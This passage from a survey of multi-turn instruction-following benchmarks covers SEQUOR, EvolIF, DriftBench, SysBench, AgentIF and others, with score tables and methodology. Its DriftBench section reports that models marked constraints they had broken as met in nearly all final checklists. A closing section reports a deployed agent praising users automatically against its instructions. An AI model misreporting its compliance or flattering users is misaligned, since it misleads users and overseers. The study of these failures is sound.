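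For Hy-MultiTurn, Ye and colleagues instead fixed the answers and scoring first, then chose 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks for difficulty and for how well they separated models, without knowing which model had produced which result. This avoids targeting particular models but still favours hard tasks, so Hy-MultiTurn's absolute scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use either.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

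Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score in the original MultiChallenge paper, 41.4%. One passage in the paper gives 38.3%, but the four category scores average 41.4%. The table shows the results from human raters for all six models, alongside their turn 3 scores on Multi-IF's English conversations. Some model versions may differ between the two benchmarks.

| Model | Multi-IF, turn 3 | Instruction retention | Inference memory | Versioned editing | Self-coherence | MultiChallenge average |
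|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 58.6% | 37.3% | 24.4% | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| o1-preview | 77.3% | 34.3% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.1% | 31.4% | 15.3% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.6% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 4.9% | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Mistral Large | 63.8% | 21.4% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 12.5% |

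Llama 3.1 405B scored highest of the six models on Multi-IF and lowest on instruction retention, and the two rankings are almost uncorrelated across all six. Six models are too few to be sure, but adding constraints to one text and applying an old rule to new requests appear to be different skills. A developer who wants a model that keeps to a user's rules would also learn more from the instruction retention score than from the average. Claude leads o1-preview by 24 points on instruction retention but by only four on the average. The categories are small, however. A score near 35% on 69 items has a standard error of almost six points, and Claude's 24.4% on versioned editing is 10 of 41 items.

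Scores have since risen. When Gupta and Siegel published their update in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7%, and they wondered whether about 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. Scale Labs now lists higher scores for Muse Spark (75.5%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (71.4%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (69.2%), which share first place because their margins of error overlap. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may score higher.

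Progress has been uneven across the four categories. Gupta and Siegel found the largest gains in inference memory, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 82%, and in instruction retention. Versioned editing remained the hardest, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best of 57.5%. Much of what now lowers overall scores is therefore not instruction following in the narrow sense.

They also reported that open models trailed the leaders by 15 to 20 points. That gap has narrowed, with Kimi K2.5, which has downloadable weights, now at 61.4% on the leaderboard. Alibaba reports 67.6% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, according to LLM Stats' *Multi-Challenge*, but the figure has not been independently checked.

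Developers' own scores can differ from Scale AI's for the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reports 69.6% for GPT-5, with o3-mini as judge, while Scale AI's leaderboard gives GPT-5 with reasoning 63.2%. At least one leaderboard result also calls for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without reasoning but only 37.2% at its maximum reasoning setting, whereas GPT-5.1 scored 12 points higher with reasoning than without. Scale AI doesn't explain the result, and a drop that large could as easily come from a fault in the test run as from a weakness in the model.

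## SEQUOR and EvolIF: long conversations scored at every turn

MultiChallenge stops at ten turns. SysBench grades every turn, but its conversations have only five. Two newer benchmarks, SEQUOR and EvolIF, grade every reply over much longer conversations. SEQUOR always runs for 50 turns, while EvolIF continues until the model fails three times in a row.

### SEQUOR: rules from real chats, applied for 50 turns

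Canaverde and colleagues started with a million conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023. A language model extracted the users' constraints on language, style, format and number. Three other models then judged each constraint on 100 different tasks. To stay in the pool, a constraint had to pass three tests on at least 70% of the tasks:

- It makes sense for many kinds of request. "Answer in at most 100 words" qualifies, but a rule about including a Python function doesn't.
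- Models don't already meet it by default, which rules out "Answer in proper English."
- The judges agree on whether a response meets it, which rules out "Write a creative response."

The 1,446 remaining constraints include using no pronouns, replying in Dutch and ending with "Thank you for asking". Real users wrote these, but SEQUOR applies them far more widely than the users probably intended. For example, someone who asks for the second and fourth sentences to rhyme probably wants that in one poem, not in 50 answers about a working day.

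To simulate users, a language model took short descriptions of 200 invented people, wrote an agenda for each person's day, and then wrote questions the person might ask along the way. Each person has 50 questions, and none depends on an earlier answer, so the script still makes sense whatever the tested model replies. The researchers combined these 200 scripts with seven patterns of constraints to make 1,400 conversations:

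- One constraint in turn 1 applies throughout.
- Three constraints in turn 1 apply throughout.
- A new constraint replaces the old one every 5 turns or every 10 turns (two patterns).
- A second and then a third constraint join the first at intervals of 5 or 10 turns (two patterns).
- In the mixed pattern, up to three constraints arrive at random intervals of one to five turns, and either join or replace the earlier ones.

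The judge, GPT-oss-120B, passes a turn only if the reply meets all the constraints in force. To test it, the researchers had two stronger models write answers that deliberately obeyed or broke a constraint. The judge flagged 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers meant to comply.

### How far accuracy falls

The table shows how much accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50, in percentage points.

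| Model | One constraint | Three at once | Replaced every 10 turns | Added every 10 turns | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
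| Average of all 11 models | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of more than 11% with one constraint, more than 40% with several, and more than 9% when constraints arrive or change at random. These are percentage points, not relative changes. Each pattern has 200 conversations, so one conversation changes a score by half a point. The three figures roughly match the drops for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, and most models did much worse. The 40-point drop applies only when constraints arrive one by one. Gemini lost 24 points when it got all three constraints at the start.

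A small drop doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy. GLM-4.7-Flash lost the least accuracy with one constraint, but only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout the mixed pattern.

Replacing a constraint brings average accuracy back to about its turn 1 level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy then falls quickly. When constraints change every ten turns, average accuracy at turn 50, nine turns after the last change, is 22.7 points below its starting level. With a single constraint, accuracy falls 26.1 points over 49 turns.

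The age of an instruction can't explain everything, though. When constraints are added during the conversation, models do worse once the third arrives than when all three are given in turn 1, even though two of the three are newer. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble remembering earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. The models' own replies may also contribute, because those written before a new constraint arrived are examples of not following it.

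Some models may have broken the rule because it was no longer in their input. When a conversation grew too long for a model to read at once, the researchers used a sliding window, which keeps only the more recent part. This may have removed the message containing the rule from GPT-oss-120B's longest conversations, since its conversations with one constraint averaged 95,000 tokens and most of the tested models can read between 128,000 and 256,000. But the missing message can't explain the 41 points that the model lost in the mixed pattern, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

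### EvolIF: a user who gives up

EvolIF, which Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Battle After Another*, has a simulated user who changes the subject, revises instructions and eventually loses patience. A program plans the user's messages in three layers:

- The topic layer decides whether to continue with the current topic, start a new one or return to an old one.
- The instruction layer adds, removes or swaps constraints for that topic.
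- The constraint layer changes details, such as a word limit.

For example, a user might ask for a packing list of at most 120 words, then lower the limit to 80 and ask for bullet points. After a digression about trains, the user returns to the list and drops the bullet points. The model now has to apply the 80-word limit without the bullets.

The constraints fall into 12 groups. Programs check nine of them, including length, capital letters and forbidden words, while GPT-4.1 judges emotion, style and suitability for an age group. A topic can have at most one constraint from each group, so the user never asks for all capitals and all lowercase at once. Language models turn the plan into natural messages. Automatic checks catch faulty messages and send them either back for rewriting or to a person.

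The user starts with a patience of 3. A turn counts as a success only if the reply meets every constraint. After turn $t$, patience is

$$P_t = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the model succeeds} \\ P_{t-1} - 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

and the conversation ends when $P_t = 0$. (The paper's formula has the two cases the wrong way round, but its text describes this rule.) The main metric is what the paper calls robustness and the abstract that Jia and colleagues published at the ACL 2026 conference calls the stability score. It is the share of successful turns in each conversation, averaged over all $D$ conversations:

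$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{s_d}{N_d}$$

where conversation $d$ has $N_d$ turns, of which $s_d$ are successful. Because every conversation ends with three failures, a model that lasts 20 turns can score at most 85% on it.

| Model | Average turns | Successful turns | Success after a failed turn | Stability score | Exact keyword counts met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 29.1% | 66.4% | 90.7% |
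| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 27.5% | 60.8% | 80.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 24.3% | 54.5% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 19.5% | 48.4% | 23.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 9.5 | 5.5 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 15.8% | 38.6% | 10.2% |

GPT-5's lead of 5.59 over Gemini 3 Pro is also in percentage points. Its size depends on which model wrote the user's messages. The lead was 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10 points with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the researchers removed the system prompt explaining the task in a test on 50 conversations, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 9 points and Llama 4 Maverick's rose by 2.

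Failures in EvolIF tend to come in runs. GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of its turns. If its failures had been independent, three in a row would have been rare, and its conversations would have averaged about 68 turns instead of 19. Failures probably cluster because a constraint the model can't meet often stays in force in the next turn. The clearest example is exact keyword counts, which Grok 4 Fast met only 9% of the time. Such a rule could use up the user's patience almost by itself. The three models best at keyword counts are also the top three overall, which suggests that EvolIF's ranking partly reflects this one skill.

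Jia and colleagues also tracked how many conversations were still running at each turn. The number fell most steeply around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, and they conclude that models begin to lose track of interleaved topics and instructions at these points. The first drop is weak evidence for this because no conversation can end before the third turn, so those that fail from the start all end at about the same time.

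### Models can restate the rules they break

These declines may occur because models forget the instructions. Kruthof (2026) tested this explanation with a benchmark called DriftBench in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. The paper first appeared in April 2026 as *Models Recall What They Violate*.

DriftBench has 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints and a list of banned approaches. A model writes a research proposal and then revises it over six turns as the user makes requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component." After each of the first five turns, the researcher copies the conversation and asks the model in the copy to restate the constraints. The answer never enters the main conversation, so it can't serve as a reminder.

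All seven models could restate the constraints in practically every run, but their proposals often departed from them. Kruthof's main metric is the share of runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but the final proposal didn't fully respect them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this share was 7.9% for GPT-5.4, 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the shares were 42.1%, 98.7% and 96.1%, respectively.

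These rates overstate the problem because they include proposals that only stretch a constraint. Under the Opus judge, 91% of the cases were of this milder kind. Among the runs they checked, human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of those with repeated requests, compared with 7.7% of those where the model wrote only one proposal. Repeated requests therefore did lead to more violations, but most proposals didn't clearly break a rule.

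The test also doesn't show that models remember the constraints as a person would. The brief is still in the conversation, so the model only has to find and copy it, as Kruthof acknowledges. A model might do this when asked and still give the brief too little weight when writing a proposal. The test does show that the models could still access the constraints.

Repeated requests for improvement did more harm than the number of turns. When the user just wrote "Continue." each time, the models kept closer to the brief. Most of the harm came early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals fell short in 42% of runs at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 (after the first request to improve) and 87% at turn 5. In some cases, a model may reasonably have treated the latest request as more important than the brief, but the models rarely said so. In their final checklists, five of the models often included a constraint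 they had departed from, and they marked it as met in 223 of 229 cases.

SEQUOR's users don't push against the rules in this way, so DriftBench can't fully explain its results. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, study conversations closer to SEQUOR's and EvolIF's, in which users add, change and withdraw constraints that programs can check. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. After training, it wrote the list correctly in 92% of turns and followed 94% of the current rules, up from 80%. But it also followed 26% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11%, so a correct list wasn't enough to make the model act on it. A further round of training, which contrasted replies that followed withdrawn rules with replies that didn't, cut the share of withdrawn rules it followed to 4%.

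SEQUOR's judge checks only the constraints in force, so a model that keeps answering in Dutch after the user cancels the instruction to do so can still pass.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

Neither SEQUOR nor EvolIF compares a long conversation with a single message containing the same information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 600 tasks, including writing Python code, querying databases and solving math problems. According to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

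One task is about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take to have 60? Models received each task in three forms:

- The whole task arrives in one message.
- The task arrives in one message, but as a list of short bullet points.
- The task arrives in pieces. The first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and each later message adds at most one fact.

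In the third form, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It chooses which piece to reveal next and words it to fit the conversation. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

The researchers tested 15 models and ran every task ten times in each form. With bullet points, models kept 95% of their whole-task score on average, so the rewording did little harm. When the task came in pieces, scores were on average 39% lower than for the whole task. GPT-4.1's score on Python tasks fell from 96.6% to 72.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on database tasks fell from 97.3% to 43.8%. If anything, the scoring favoured the conversations, because each one counted as a success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, even after several wrong ones.

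The drop came mostly from inconsistency. For each task, the researchers compared a model's best runs (90th percentile) with its worst (10th percentile). The best runs scored 16% lower in the piece-by-piece form, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in another. Reducing the randomness of the models' output hardly helped.

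The problem doesn't require a long conversation, since giving the task in just two pieces was enough to cause it in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. ComplexIF, however, found no decline over four to ten turns. In a seventh task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation, and both models did about as well as with the full text. Each new piece left the earlier translation intact, whereas a new fact about snowballs can change the entire answer.

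This experiment tests something slightly different from instruction following, because the later messages supply missing facts as well as rules, and the model may answer before it has them all. In SEQUOR, each question is complete when the user asks it, and the model only has to apply a rule given earlier.

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% in a repeat of the experiment by Laban's team. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same kinds of task and found drops of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

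### How much harm a model's own replies do

Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. Adding a last message that repeated all the facts raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it was given the bullet points without any earlier conversation. Since the last message contained all the necessary information, the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

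To test the effect of the replies directly, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the last reply again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average drop. In a smaller sample, replacement text as long as the original replies gave almost the same result, so the improvement wasn't just due to a shorter conversation.

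The average effect was small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software tools but lowered them by 13 points on Python tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without its replies. Ye and colleagues' swapped histories likewise helped on some tasks and made little difference on others.

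In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. This probably overstates how often a single bad reply caused the failure, because they tried about six replacements per conversation, and a conversation that went badly once may go better on a second attempt anyway. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

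Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks split across turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7% after it learned, among other things, to hold back its answer in the intermediate turns.

### Users who never complain

The simulated users in these tests never point out mistakes. If a model stops replying in Dutch at turn 10, SEQUOR's user asks the next question. EvolIF's user can leave, but its messages follow a plan that doesn't depend on the replies, so the model is never told that it has failed. EvolIF's low success rate after failed turns therefore shows how rarely models correct themselves unprompted, not how well they respond to a complaint.

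Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because real users can be unclear, change their minds or never supply all the information. That seems plausible for tasks whose details arrive over several turns. For rules that apply throughout a conversation, simulations could either overstate or understate how well models do with real users. Many people would remind the model as soon as it broke a rule, which could help because SEQUOR's results suggest that models follow a fresh instruction well at first.

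When a model drops a rule early in one of these conversations, its context fills with more and more of its own replies that break the rule. A low score at turn 50 may reflect a mistake at turn 10 rather than difficulty with long conversations. This hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, because users would experience the same failure. A developer trying to fix the model needs to know the cause, and could find it by replaying the conversation with the faulty replies corrected. This test is limited because, as Li and colleagues point out, a real user might have responded differently to the corrected replies.

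## SysBench: system messages that must hold in every turn

In SEQUOR and EvolIF, the user sets the rules and would probably notice if the model broke them. A developer's system prompt has to work in every turn, even for requests the developer never thought of. If the travel app's packing list runs to 200 words, a user who doesn't know about the limit has no reason to complain, and the developer may never find out.

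Models that can follow constraints in a user's message don't always follow the same constraints in a system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, when they moved IFEval's constraints into the system prompt and left the basic request in the user's message. On this version, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.8%, GPT-4o 78.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 66.2%.

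### Five hundred system messages, five turns each

To build SysBench, Qin and colleagues collected thousands of system messages from online logs. Trained annotators chose 500 and rewrote them so that the task was explicit and the constraints varied. GPT-4o helped draft five user messages for each, which the annotators also rewrote. The tested model writes all five replies. Each turn has a checklist of the constraints that apply to it, 2.4 on average, and GPT-4o judges the reply against it. Its verdicts matched human ones more than 94% of the time.

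One system message, originally in Chinese, gives the model the role of an adviser on government policy. The table shows a simplified checklist for the conversation's five turns, with results for an imaginary model.

| Turn | The user asks about | Constraints that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxes for a new business, starting with "Hello" | Introduce yourself; name a regulation | Meets both |
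| 2 | Penalties for tax evasion | Refuse in a serious tone | Meets it |
| 3 | Data protection, with suggestions | Name a regulation; give at least three suggestions | Gives only two suggestions |
| 4 | Labour law | Name a regulation; include a set sentence listing the main labour laws | Meets both |
| 5 | Intellectual property | Name a regulation; answer in English | Answers in Chinese |

Turn 2 is what Qin and colleagues call a misaligned request, one that conflicts with the system message. The model should refuse it or ignore the conflicting part. SysBench has 549 such requests among its 2,500 turns. The user isn't necessarily trying to override the developer. A business owner might have a good reason to ask about tax penalties, but the benchmark still counts a refusal as correct. Direct conflicts between developer and user instructions, which benchmarks such as IHEval test, are only part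 of this category.

In 356 of the conversations, including this one, later messages build on earlier ones. In the other 144, which the researchers call parallel, each message makes sense on its own.

### One session, three scores

SysBench scores each constraint, each turn and each session. Suppose a session has $n$ turns and turn $j$ has $c_j$ constraints. Let $s_{jk}$ be 1 if the reply in turn $j$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 if not, and let $T_j$ be 1 only if the reply meets all of them. The three scores for the session are

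$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{k=1}^{c_j}s_{jk}, \qquad \text{ISR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_j, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}T_1T_2\cdots T_a$$

and the benchmark averages each over all 500 sessions.

- The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) averages the share of constraints met in each turn. In the example, the shares are 1, 1, ½, 1 and ½, so the score is 80%.
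- The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of turns with no mistakes. Turns 1, 2 and 4 pass, which gives 60%.
- The session stability rate (SSR) counts how many turns in a row the model gets right from the start. The count stops at turn 3, so the score is two out of five, or 40%.

Like FollowBench's CSL, the stability score depends heavily on when a mistake occurs. A single error reduces the score to 80% if it occurs in turn 5, but to 0% if it occurs in turn 1. An adviser that forgets to introduce itself in turn 1 and then follows every rule would score 0%, although its behavior is hardly unstable. The per-turn score is therefore a better guide to how often users will see a broken rule.

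### Scores in 2024 and 2025

The original results cover 16 models, most of them now obsolete. The table shows seven of them and also splits the per-turn score by type of request.

| Model | Per constraint | Per turn | Per session | Turns that fit the system message | Misaligned turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 76.6% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
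| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 74.1% | 51.8% | 75.8% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 76.1% | 61.7% | 39.6% | 65.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 60.3% | 36.6% | 60.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 43.2% | 20.8% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 47.0% | 26.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% | 18.6% |

Most models did worse on misaligned requests, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the models not giving the system message enough priority. GPT-3.5 did better on them, perhaps because a misaligned request may need only a short refusal, while a request that fits the system message needs a full answer that satisfies both the developer and the user.

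SysBench also reports the share of sessions in which a model had made no mistakes by the end of each turn. For GPT-4o, it fell from 84.8% after turn 1 to 33.7% after turn 5 in sessions with dependent turns. This share can't rise, because a failed session stays failed, so the fall doesn't by itself mean that the model was losing track of the system message.

A more useful figure is how often a model got the next turn right when it had made no mistakes so far. In the same conversations, GPT-4o's rates over the five turns work out at 85%, 81%, 78%, 82% and 78%, so most of its decline comes from having more chances to fail. DeepSeek-V2's rates were 78%, 73%, 68%, 63% and 51%, so it got worse as the conversation went on, even in the sessions it had handled best.

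Dependent turns might seem harder, since the model has to combine the system message with what came before. But GPT-4o did worse when the turns were independent. It got turn 1 right in only 77.8% of those sessions, and its stability score was 48.9%, compared with 56.7% for dependent turns. (The paper lists 54.4% for independent turns, but that is the model's overall score.)

Newer models have much closer scores. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model, gives per-turn SysBench scores for ten models from 2025. Qwen3-235B led with 83.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 82.2%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each had 80.6%. The lowest score was 77.4%. The same ten models ranged from 37.0% to 65.2% on MultiChallenge, so by then SysBench did little to distinguish leading models.

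The judge's errors may partly explain why scores clustered so far below 100%. If a judge wrongly failed 6% of constraints, a flawless model would pass only about 86% of turns with 2.4 constraints each. GPT-4o presumably also passed some constraints that people would have failed, so the highest achievable score is probably above 86%.

### Which constraints are hard

Each constraint in SysBench belongs to one of six types. The table gives the share of constraints that models met.

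| Type | Example | Average of 16 models | GPT-4o | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Be a spy named Alex | 88.6% | 93.5% | 81.0% |
| Background | Assume that people can travel between stars | 78.8% | 87.2% | 64.1% |
| Format | Keep each sentence to 20 words | 72.0% | 87.4% | 55.0% |
| Action | Refuse questions about religion | 70.0% | 86.8% | 46.7% |
| Content | End every reply with "Glad to help" | 70.0% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
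| Style | Use a formal, academic tone | 68.1% | 86.5% | 43.3% |

*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from a company that helped develop SysBench, describes role and format constraints as generally easier, and action and style constraints as harder for all models. The role scores clearly fit this pattern, perhaps because role constraints often come up when the user simply asks who the assistant is. The rest of the pattern is weak, since format averages only two points above action, and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on action constraints (88.9%) than on any other type.

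GPT-4o's scores for the last four types are within a point of each other, which suggests that it followed style instructions about as well as format instructions.

### RealGuardrails: prompts from published chatbots

Mu and colleagues built a benchmark, RealGuardrails, from system prompts that people had written for OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They focus on guardrails, meaning any rule with a clear pass or fail. The collected prompts averaged 5.1 guardrails each. The benchmark uses 14 of these prompts, edited for clarity, with an added rule to stay on task.

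In one test case, the system prompt tells the model to write sales emails and not to engage with other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook. GPT-4o replied that it could only help with sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

The researchers wrote 239 cases like this by hand. Some fit the system prompt and others conflict with it, but none uses technical tricks to get past the model's defences. About half add a list of banned words. Another 504 cases include 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. GPT-4o judges the replies and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134.

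| Model | Handwritten cases | Distractor cases |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after further training | 66.9% | 81.0% |

With 239 handwritten cases, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about six points, so GPT-4o, Gemini and the retrained Llama are indistinguishable in the first column. o3-mini's lead is much larger. DeepSeek R1, which also reasons before it answers, beat DeepSeek V3 by 21 points on distractors but not on the handwritten cases. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model more with finding the relevant rule among irrelevant text than with settling a conflict.

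Distractors spread over several user and assistant turns were usually more effective than the same examples in one message. In a test on the retrained Llama, adding more distractors also made them more effective. As in SEQUOR, the earlier replies may act as examples of not following the instructions.

The retrained Llama learned from pairs of replies to other prompts from the same sources. In each pair, GPT-4o wrote the preferred reply and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. Since GPT-4o is also the judge, some of the gain could come from imitating its style. But the model learned more than style, because its score also rose from 66.2% to 83.8% on the IFEval version with constraints in the system prompt.

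In another experiment, the researchers added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text" to the system prompt of a Monkey Island adventure game. The user's messages triggered the rules without contradicting them, and a program checked the replies. All five models tested, including o3-mini, handled a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose towards 20. Many real system prompts have that many rules or more.

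### AgentIF: system prompts from working agents

Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, tend to have even longer system prompts. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. Forty came from the code-sharing site GitHub and 10 from commercial use. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each prompt. After filtering and rewriting by annotators, the benchmark had 707 instructions, each combining a system prompt with a request. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

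A program, GPT-4o or a combination of the two checks each constraint.

| Model | Constraints stated directly | Conditional constraints | Tool constraints | All constraints | Instructions followed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 59.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 43.2% | 58.5% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 57.9% | 22.2% |
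| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 36.6% | 43.5% | 53.6% | 19.9% |

The best model followed only 27.2% of instructions completely, but this is far more than one would expect from the constraint scores. A model that met each of 12 constraints independently 60% of the time would complete about one instruction in 460. Failures must therefore cluster, as they do in FollowBench. AgentIF also skips conditional constraints whose condition doesn't apply, so many responses face fewer than 12 checks.

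Conditional constraints were hard for every model. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had failed and restated them as unconditional rules. The models then succeeded in somewhat more than 30% of cases, which suggests that in those cases they had misjudged whether the condition applied. They still broke the rule in the remaining cases, so misjudging the condition explained only a minority of the failures.

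The most common tool errors were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one. Performance also fell as instructions grew longer, and almost no response to an instruction of more than 6,000 words met every constraint. The researchers recommend splitting such tasks into parts with shorter instructions.

Later scores are only slightly higher. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 met 66.1% of AgentIF's constraints, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4o. The test settings may have lowered Opus's score, because the same comparison gives it only 89.1% on IFEval with loose scoring, well below GPT-5's 95.9% with strict scoring in 2025. An eight-billion-parameter model trained for the same paper reached 62.6% on AgentIF. Such a small gap between a small model and a leading one suggests that some failures may be due to unclear constraints or checks that reject good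 responses.

### What a deployed agent did with its system prompt

All these benchmarks use requests prepared for a test. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) instead compares a working agent's conversations with its system prompt. The paper appeared in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, guided young adults through four sessions of reflection on their careers in a randomized trial. The trial's other participants answered nearly the same questions in a written survey.

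The trial ran twice in 2025, first with students and then with a national online sample. The trial's team rewrote the system prompt between the two studies. Nepal and colleagues used two language models, which they had first checked against human coders, to analyze all 17,930 turns from 185 people's conversations.

| Behaviour | Instruction in study 1 | Result | Instruction in study 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
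| Replies of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% of turns | Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of turns |
| Validation (praise, approval or reassurance) | Don't overdo positive feedback | 84% of turns | Don't be overly agreeable or validate everything | 52% of turns |
| Challenging the user | None | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |
| Several questions at once | Ask only one at a time | 39% of turns | None | 42% of turns |
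| Scripted ending | Follow the script | 97% of sessions | Follow the script | 98% of sessions |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that are easy to check, although they note that it didn't always follow even those. In study 1, it often broke the rule about asking one question at a time, and only 7% of sessions reached the required minimum of 15 user responses. In study 2, the share of replies that kept to the sentence cap fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

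The fall in validation from 84% to 52% may not be due to the stricter instruction. The participants changed along with the prompt, and the average reply shortened from 3.8 sentences to 2.3, which left less room for praise.

The agent praised users in 52% of its turns, but it didn't necessarily disobey in all of them, because the instruction didn't forbid all praise. The figure also includes openers as brief as "Great". The researchers estimate that without these, the agent praised users in about a third of its turns. The rate of praise hardly depended on what users had said, which is better evidence that the agent praised them automatically. It stayed between 48% and 57% whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a minimal answer, though it rose to 67% when they committed to something.

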